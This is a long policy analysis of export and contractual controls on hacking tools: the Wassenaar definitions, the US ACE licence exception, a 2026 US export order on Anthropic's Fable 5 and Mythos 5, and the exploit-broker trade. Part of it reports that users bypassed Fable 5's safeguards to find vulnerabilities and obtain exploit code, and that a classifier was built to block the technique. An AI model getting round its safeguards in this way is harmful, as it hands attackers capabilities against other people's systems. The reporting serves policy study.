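Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definitions covered far more than their drafters meant. In their view, the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. Their first example was Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to change how software runs so they can patch it, monitor it and look for faults. Another was BlackICE, an early firewall for home computers, which installed itself by altering how Windows ran. The controls on generating intrusion software also threatened research on programs that write exploits automatically, which defenders use to decide which flaws to fix first.

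Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, made the more fundamental objection that the definition had replaced the user's intent with the programmer's. The drafters had tried to describe a technical capability so that officials wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions. But the "standard" way for a program to run is the way its programmers meant it to run, and nobody can reliably work that out from the code. A security patch, like intrusion software, also makes a program follow new instructions from outside.

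An ordinary patch doesn't hide from monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition, and the patch example is weaker than it seems. Exploits and penetration-testing tools are different because useful exploits have to defeat existing protections. As Bratus notes, a defender learns very little from an exploit that those protections already stop. The first part of the definition therefore excluded many harmless programs but did not distinguish a tester's exploit from a spy's.

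Bratus and colleagues proposed a different test, which would have covered "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it didn't create and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. The test focused on sending data out because surveillance depends on it. Since the definition also depended on permission, a licensing officer would still have struggled with some products, because the same program can send data with permission on one computer and without it on another.

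### The American proposal of 2015

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls dual-use exports, proposed a rule to apply the 2013 entries. The proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It expressly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, as well as unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for any product with zero-day exploits.

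An American security company might therefore have needed a licence to send details of an unpatched flaw to its own engineers in Berlin. The bureau promised to look favourably on exports to many American subsidiaries and to commercial partners in friendly countries, but the company would still have had to apply, and the flaw could have become dangerous while it waited.

The bureau asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and received almost 300 comments. Many said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden honest business, and that controls on technology could cripple research. In a formal comment, Bratus (2015) called the language "overbroad, vague" and said that the bureau's attempts to clarify it hadn't helped. Google also objected. Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, described unintended consequences for companies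 that respond to security problems. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted by Pindrop, had to explain to the Wassenaar negotiators "what they were catching and what they were missing". Researchers regularly send proofs of concept and captured malware across borders, and the controls could have obstructed this.

Many of the objectors had a commercial interest in fewer controls, but the American government accepted that the international text was the problem. It went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate that text instead of amending its own proposal.

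### Who receives the information?

The member states agreed on three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the entries on equipment and software by replacing the vaguer terms "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates, if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

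The exemption for vulnerability disclosure depends on the recipient as well as the purpose. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. The exemption therefore covers a researcher who sends the details of an exploit to PHP's maintainers, but not one who sends them to a broker. An official can check who received the details much more easily than why someone wrote the exploit.

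The exemption covers only technology, which in export law means know-how, and doesn't exempt finished tools. Some companies later complained that researchers also share information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. The American bureau replied that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques, wasn't controlled anyway.

American export law also does not cover most published software and technology, so a researcher may need a licence to send an exploit privately to one colleague abroad but not to post it publicly. In criminal law, by contrast, the German court and the British prosecutors both treat open posting as more suspicious than sharing within a trusted group. Export law protects open publication for good reasons, including free research, but this means that the way of sharing an exploit most likely to reach an attacker is also the least controlled.

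### How licence exception ACE works

The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets a seller export a controlled product without applying for permission if the sale meets certain conditions. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that intrusion software itself is not controlled, so the seller must first work out whether the product is one of the related systems or technologies that are. The seller must then complete four checks.

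| Check | ACE is unavailable if | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The country is under the strictest American restrictions, like Iran or North Korea | None |
| Government buyer | The buyer is, or acts for, the government of a country on any of several lists of concern | National incident response teams in a few friendlier countries, such as Israel, when they are dealing with an incident or a vulnerability |
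| Private buyer | The buyer is in a country of national security concern or under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia | Banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries; vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| Expected use | The seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system or its data without the owner's permission | None |

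Suppose an American company sells a tool that the rule controls. It can supply a private testing firm in France without a licence, as long as it has no reason to expect unauthorised use. It can also supply a bank in China. But it will generally need a licence to supply a testing firm in China, even if that firm has a signed contract for every test it performs. It will also generally need one to supply an Israeli ministry, though not a private company in Israel. If a sale fails one of the checks, the company may still apply for a licence.

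The first three checks use facts a seller can look up, the buyer's location and type, as crude substitutes for purpose. An honest tester in Shanghai fails, while a criminal who sets up a plausible testing firm in Paris passes unless the seller has noticed something wrong. Only the fourth check deals with permission, and it depends on what the seller knew, not on what the buyer planned.

The bureau published the final version in May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Exporters had asked when they would have "reason to know" about unauthorised use. The bureau referred them to its general know-your-customer guidance and declined to write any specific to security tools. One company objected that it would have to find out whether foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement.

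In the final version, the bureau also copied the check on expected use into the licence exception for products with certain encryption functions. These products fall under different rules, and their exception had no such check, so a seller could have avoided the check by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

Opinions differ on how much work ACE saves. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicts that it will help with only a narrow set of exports. The bureau expected the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year and estimated the cost of the paperwork at $2,520. That estimate allows about half an hour to fill in each form but excludes the cost of finding out whether a form is necessary. One exporter called it a gross underestimate, but none offered an alternative figure.

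By August 2026, the United States had used export controls against two AI models but had not rewritten its exception for hacking tools. The May 2022 text was still in force, according to the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online edition of the rule.

### Few public cases

Very few public cases seem to have tested the export controls. In 2016, the Italian government revoked the general licence that let Hacking Team, a company in Milan, export its spyware, so it needed approval for individual sales outside the European Union. In May 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. There appears to be no public American prosecution for falsely claiming the ACE licence exception. The best-known American measures against spyware sellers have been trade restrictions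 and sanctions on named companies.

The Italian and German cases concerned companies that sold surveillance systems to governments, the trade that the drafters had in mind in 2013. Licensing also made the Munich prosecutors' task simpler, because they didn't have to prove what a program was for. They had to show that the company needed a licence and didn't have one.

The small number of cases doesn't show how well the controls work, because companies may have obeyed them or broken them unnoticed. Violations can go unnoticed because software crosses borders without passing through customs. Criminal law is also hard to enforce against attackers abroad, whom courts often can't reach. *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime*, a 2025 essay, observes that criminal justice is no longer the preferred answer to cyber threats.

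### What can an AI company borrow?

The export rules at first described only the tool. They later added the buyer, the owner's permission and the seller's knowledge, but these still matter only if the tool fits the description. AI companies' filters similarly pick out security requests first and then examine them more closely. The companies can correct a bad definition much faster, however. Anthropic changed its limits on vulnerability searches within three months of launching Fable 5, whereas the Wassenaar states took four years to amend their text.

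Checks on the buyer transfer best to AI, because a company can do them before the first request arrives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes already do this. The German court's advice to document each client's consent is also useful, because anyone auditing approved testers could check those records.

A test based on what the seller knows is harder to apply to AI companies. An account's history can give a company reason to know that a user is attacking strangers' systems, but a new user has no history. AI companies also have far more decisions to make. The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about 1,000 shipments a year in its new categories would qualify for License Exception ACE, few enough for a seller to spend hours on each.

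Large numbers also make it unclear what a company "knows". Suppose again that it receives 100,000 security requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. It has no reason to believe that any particular user is likely to be an attacker, but it can be almost certain that answering everyone will help some attackers. The Berlin professor was in the same position, since he assumed that a small share of his students misused the tools he gave them and had heard of cases. The court didn't decide whether he had accepted this misuse, because it had already ruled that his tools had no criminal purpose. An AI company that is asked for a working exploit can't rely on that ruling about purpose.

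When a user asks a model to write an exploit, most of the evidence that courts use to judge a program's purpose doesn't exist yet, such as how its maker advertised it, how many people use it lawfully and what happened to its victims. The user is in effect the program's developer, and the request may be the only outward sign of what they intend.

An AI company can refuse a request on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to convict, since a refusal doesn't send anyone to prison. It also doesn't have to decide every case in seconds. When a sale fails the checks for ACE, the seller can apply for a licence, and the company could likewise let a refused user submit a contract for a person to review. That would suit penetration testers, who usually plan their tests well in advance. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face in July, when its staff needed an answer while still working out what the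 intruder had done.

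## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

In June 2026, the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

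Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off until the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

### The warning and the letter

The day before the letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary with concerns about the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

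Officials believed that users could bypass the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the issue was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

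The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to the warning. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic had not taken seriously the request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything.

### How strong was the security case?

The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. A bypass that exposes minor flaws might later expose serious ones, and officials had to decide before anyone could establish how much this bypass could expose.

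*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used Mythos. According to Axios, the administration had threatened export controls some weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without being threatened. Anthropic also said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the bypass. Still, the suspicion was plausible, since unauthorised users had reached an earlier version of Mythos in April and a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage in 2025.

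William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls let rivals gain military capabilities if they are too weak, but cost American companies revenue and push customers towards foreign alternatives if they are too strict. He adds that leaks matter more now that the United States has a close competitor in AI, and he doubts that any technical fix for a model's safeguards will be permanent.

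The bypass itself was a weaker reason for the controls. Anthropic found in its tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, which the company's first statement did not mention. But Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The department did not restrict those other models. If Anthropic is right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little of what the report had shown.

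The order therefore has to be justified by what else the bypass might have unlocked. Fox Business reports that the administration believes the bypass unlocked Mythos's full security abilities. Anthropic says nobody had found a bypass that broad. It also says the government's own testers at CAISI later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with the administration's view.

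### Nationality as a stand-in for purpose

The government wanted to keep the models from hostile intelligence services and criminals, but its order blocked foreigners, who are a different group. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a model's 100,000 security users are attackers, and foreigners make up 90% of the attackers and 60% of everyone else. Blocking all foreigners would stop 90 attackers and about 60,000 legitimate users. About 1 in 670 foreign users would be an attacker, compared with 1 in 1,000 users overall, so nationality would be weak evidence that any particular person was an attacker. The ten American attackers would keep their access, and so would any foreigner with a stolen American account.

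The June order would have been more informative if it had applied to fewer countries. It treated a private testing firm in France the same as one in China, while the American rules on exporting hacking tools treat them differently.

Even a test as crude as nationality was too hard to apply. A company can ask for passports when it vets a few thousand specialists over several weeks, but Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the order took effect at once. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies also build models into internal tools, customer services and automated agents. Anthropic may know which company is paying but not who is using the tool. To comply, each of those companies would have had to check the nationality of its own staff and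 customers.

Defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that they came from questions ordinary defenders would ask an AI. She called the order an "own goal" if its aim was national defence.

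The shutdown's harm to defenders is easier to see than its benefit. Nobody has shown publicly that it stopped an attack, but a prevented attack would leave no trace. Both groups could switch to other models for tasks those models could do. Mythos 5's partners had more to lose because they had been using abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

The order could even have delayed repairs to the safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to make them.

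### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards against diversion, in which the model reaches someone it wasn't meant for. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

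This changed the test for access from nationality to membership of an approved organisation. A French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 again, but an American at an unapproved one still had to wait for Anthropic to restore access. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off for everyone, which makes sense if officials trusted the approved organisations more than the safeguards.

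Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. CAISI tested the new safeguards before the department withdrew the order.

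In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, CyberScoop expected defensive work with Fable 5 to become even harder because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, and it could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So the change probably did little to reduce what a user could get from Anthropic's models overall, though it may have blocked a way to get something more harmful.

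For future models, Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to the most capable ones and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear how the company had met the department's concerns about foreign access. The known changes all concerned the safeguards and Anthropic's cooperation with the government. The order had named foreigners, but officials withdrew it without any public solution for identifying them.

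### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific customers. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

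The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled chip designs to a German engineer in California counts as sending them to Germany. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

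*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual support for the risk, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

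Lawyers mainly question whether using a model counts as receiving technology. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

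The government could reply that a competitor can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the mere possibility of copying a model shouldn't make access to it an export, because ordinary software isn't treated that way. Giving a foreigner a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

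Rozenshtein, who called the legal basis plausible, offers the government a better argument. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer could be such information. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking system fits that definition much more naturally than an answer about cooking. But this argument would support controlling particular answers, as filters already try to do, while the letter restricted the whole model.

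Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

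Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending. Anthropic, which had obeyed the order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced a similar restriction without an export order. Two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said this was not how it preferred to release models. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the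 model to the public on 9 July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government reviews of new models and ruled out compulsory licences. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the wider release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI received its request while Fable 5 was still offline, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

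The request caused less disruption because it came before the release. Nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into their work, and OpenAI could choose its first users instead of sorting millions of existing ones. Defenders outside the chosen group still had to wait about two weeks.

### China's draft rules

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict Chinese companies from deploying abroad any models that contain the listed technology. It would not restrict foreigners' use of those models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order had restricted that kind of use.

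| Measure | What it restricts | Who can still use the model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US letter, 12 June | Any access by foreign nationals | In law, Americans; in practice, nobody | Binding |
| US letter, 26 June | The same, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | Named organisations, including their foreign staff | Binding |
| US request to OpenAI, June | The first release of GPT-5.6 | Approved partners | Voluntary |
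| Chinese draft, October | Deploying models with listed technology abroad | Foreigners who connect to a hosted service | Proposed; consultation ended on 15 November |

The draft avoids the problem of checking nationality, because the authorities can find out where a company installs a model far more easily than who is using it. It would also prohibit some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, says the prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence.

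China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse, including misuse of systems that can write and modify malware on their own. The draft only partly serves that aim. It leaves hosted access unrestricted, which makes some sense because a developer can filter requests and close accounts when a model stays on its servers. But a foreign attacker could still ask a hosted Chinese model for an exploit, and the draft would rely on the developer's own safeguards to block the request. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it without permission from either government.

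## Did exploit sellers manage to restrict what buyers did?

Long before governments restricted AI models, private companies sold zero-day exploits and promised to supply only approved customers. A researcher finds a flaw, writes an exploit for it and sells the exploit to a broker. The broker sells it to intelligence agencies and police forces, or to companies that build it into spyware for those agencies. Some companies do all of this themselves. Everyone involved wants the flaw to stay secret, because a patch makes the exploit nearly worthless.

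In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an exploit that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. By 2024, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for exploits that could break into an iPhone.

### What the sellers promised

The French company Vupen, which wrote its own exploits, said it sold only to government agencies in NATO countries and their partners. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, later started Zerodium, which described its customers as government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. Crowdfense told TechCrunch in 2024 that it followed American sanctions even though it was based in the United Arab Emirates.

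These policies restrict who can buy an exploit but hardly restrict what the buyer does with it. An agency in a NATO country can use the same exploit against a terrorist or a journalist. The Russian broker Operation Zero has roughly the opposite policy and sells to the Russian government and other countries outside NATO. Vupen and Operation Zero both chose customers by alliance, which doesn't show whether a buyer will use the exploit lawfully.

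Bekrar acknowledged another limit in 2012, when he told *Forbes* that a weapons seller can't ensure that one agency won't pass the weapons to another. Vupen increased this risk by selling the same exploit to several agencies. If ten agencies hold an exploit and each independently has a 5% chance of letting it reach someone else, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

### Hacking Team's customer list

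Hacking Team, the Milan company that lost its general export licence in 2016, had a stricter policy on paper. It said it sold spyware only to governments, refused those on international blacklists, and would stop supporting a customer that used its products for serious human rights abuses.

In 2014, researchers at Citizen Lab, a digital surveillance research group at the University of Toronto, traced Hacking Team's spyware to 21 suspected government users, including Sudan and Ethiopia. The company did not confirm who its customers were. In July 2015, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files. Invoices and emails in the files showed that its customers had included Sudan's intelligence service and agencies in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kazakhstan.

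The files also showed that the policy had some effect. Hacking Team cut off the Sudanese agency in late 2014, and suspended the Ethiopian one in 2015 after Citizen Lab reported for a second time that someone was using the spyware against Ethiopian journalists abroad. But managers then discussed restoring Ethiopia's service under closer supervision. The company acted only after outsiders had investigated, and it stood to lose a sale if it accepted their findings.

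The leak also embarrassed Netragard, an American broker that had sold Hacking Team an exploit without knowing who Hacking Team's customers were. Within weeks, Netragard closed its exploit business, and its chief executive, Adriel Desautels, said the leak had proved that the company couldn't adequately vet new buyers' ethics and intentions.

### NSO Group's contract terms

The Israeli company NSO Group has published much more detailed rules for Pegasus, its phone spyware. According to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023*, the company scores each country from 1 to 100, based on indices of matters such as press freedom and corruption, and doesn't deal with countries that score below 25. It rejected about 10% of potential new sales between 2021 and 2023 over human rights concerns. Israel's export authority must also approve each sale.

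Customers must agree to use Pegasus only to prevent or investigate terrorism and serious crime. They must obtain any warrant their own law requires and must not target people for their political opinions. NSO can also enforce some terms technically. It configures each customer's system to match the contract and export licence, and it has a "kill switch" that shuts the system down and disconnects it from phones already infected. An audit log that customers can't alter records each operator's activity.

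NSO says it can't see in real time how customers use Pegasus, and that it reads the audit log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. A customer that refuses to cooperate can lose access, but NSO must first have a reason to investigate. The "vast majority" of recent allegations came from outsiders such as journalists and human rights groups. Between January 2021 and December 2023, NSO received 39 reports of possible misuse and opened 19 investigations. It suspended or terminated six customers, which cost it $57 million in revenue.

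NSO sometimes enforced its terms, at considerable expense, but the first suspicion of misuse rarely came from its own controls. NSO credits its compliance work for a fall in the number of reports, but the fall could also mean that the spyware had become harder to find or that NSO had fewer customers.

Outsiders can no longer track how many customers NSO refuses or drops. The annual report it published in January 2026 left out those numbers, which earlier reports had included, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. In February 2025, Amnesty International found that someone had used NSO's Pegasus spyware to target two Serbian journalists.

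NSO and its critics also disagree about what counts as misuse. The Record reports that NSO appeared to suggest in court filings that customers can legitimately spy on opposition politicians. This can be consistent with a ban on targeting people for their opinions, because a politician can also be a criminal. But NSO's list of serious crimes includes financial crime, which a government can easily allege against an opponent. Limiting a customer to certain purposes by contract does little if the customer decides whether its own use complies.

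### What WhatsApp's lawsuit found

In 2019, WhatsApp discovered that someone had used a flaw in its software to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. Citizen Lab helped identify more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. WhatsApp then sued NSO.

NSO had long said that only its customers operated its Pegasus spyware, but WhatsApp used sworn testimony from NSO's executives to argue otherwise. One filing quoted in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* calls the customers' role "minimal": they entered a phone number and pressed a button, and the system did the rest. An NSO vice-president testified that the company had set up the WhatsApp accounts and servers that delivered the spyware and sent back the data. NSO maintained that only customers operate the system and said it had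 no access to the intelligence they gathered.

Both descriptions could be partly true, because a company can run a system without looking at what passes through it. But if NSO controlled the servers, it could have chosen to see more than it did. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that an NSO employee acknowledged in testimony ten cases of abuse so severe that the company had disconnected the service. One of the victims was Princess Haya, whose former husband, the ruler of Dubai, had hacked her phone.

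Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024. The claims concerned NSO's own access to WhatsApp's systems, so the court didn't have to decide which targets were suspected criminals and which were dissidents, or why any government wanted their data. A customer's lawful purpose would not have given NSO permission to use WhatsApp's servers for hacking.

In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. In October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). Courthouse News reports that she limited them to nine times the compensation because she lacked sufficient grounds to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

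The final judgment of $4,447,190 was a weak financial deterrent. A damages expert in the case said NSO had charged up to $6.8 million for a single one-year licence to use its WhatsApp exploits.

Hamilton's permanent injunction against targeting WhatsApp and its users could cost NSO far more. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that in December 2025 she refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal, although NSO had predicted "catastrophic" damage to its business. The appeal challenges the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

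Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026, Meta said it had stopped new phishing attempts linked to NSO and asked the court to hold the company in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). As evidence, Meta cited one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical and behavioural signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp didn't want to disclose exactly how he found them, because spyware makers could use the details to avoid detection.

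Hamilton rejected the request in October. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports her saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. She found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach clearly enough, so NSO may still have violated the injunction. An AI company can ban an account without convincing a judge, but it must also decide how much evidence to reveal when a banned user asks for it. A full answer helps an innocent user respond but also shows an attacker how to avoid the next ban.

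### The executive who sold to a Russian broker

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sold exploits only to the US government and select allies, a much narrower list of customers than NSO's. Peter Williams, who became its general manager in October 2024, got round that restriction by stealing exploits and selling them himself.

The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructed the case from court records in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In April 2022, Williams contacted Operation Zero under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000. Over the next three years, he signed a separate contract for each stolen tool. The contracts typically paid him once the buyer had confirmed that the code worked, and paid him more if it kept working. The buyer promised him over $4 million in total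 and paid him at least $1.3 million in cryptocurrency.

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant had Williams oversee an internal inquiry, which found no breach of the company's secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected a device to the internet. Trenchant also dismissed one of Williams' subordinates, who told TechCrunch that he had done nothing wrong. Zero Day reports that, according to prosecutors, Williams stood by while the subordinate took the blame.

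Williams was still selling exploits in June 2025, when he agreed to sell another for $500,000 days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the theft. He confessed in August, after the agents confronted him with their evidence, and pleaded guilty in October to two counts of stealing trade secrets.

On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he had stolen eight exploit components and admitted causing his employer a $35 million loss. He had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. In May, the court set restitution at $10 million; prosecutors had requested $35 million.

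On the day of the sentence, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions against Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies (*Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, 2026). Baker McKenzie notes that the coordinated action by the Treasury and State Departments was the first use of a law against people who profit from stolen American trade secrets.

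The sanctions also show how hard it is to know who a buyer is. Zelenyuk had set up a second company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier American sanctions, according to *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*, a State Department announcement reprinted by Scoop.

American officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. His lawyer argued that he had picked the exploits he thought least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors couldn't show he knew or intended that Operation Zero would supply a government. Even if that is true, he couldn't limit what the next buyer did.

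Google traced Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, from a customer of a surveillance company to state-linked spies and then to criminals who wanted money, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Two anonymous former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google's findings don't show that Williams sold these exploits.

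### Who found the breaches?

| Seller | What exposed the breach | What the seller's own controls did |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Outside researchers, then a hacker's leak | Cut off or suspended some customers, in Ethiopia's case after researchers had reported abuse |
| NSO Group | WhatsApp's security staff, outside researchers and a lawsuit | Cut off some customers, after reports that came mostly from outsiders |
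| Trenchant | An FBI warning and investigation | Produced an inquiry that the thief oversaw and that failed to identify him |

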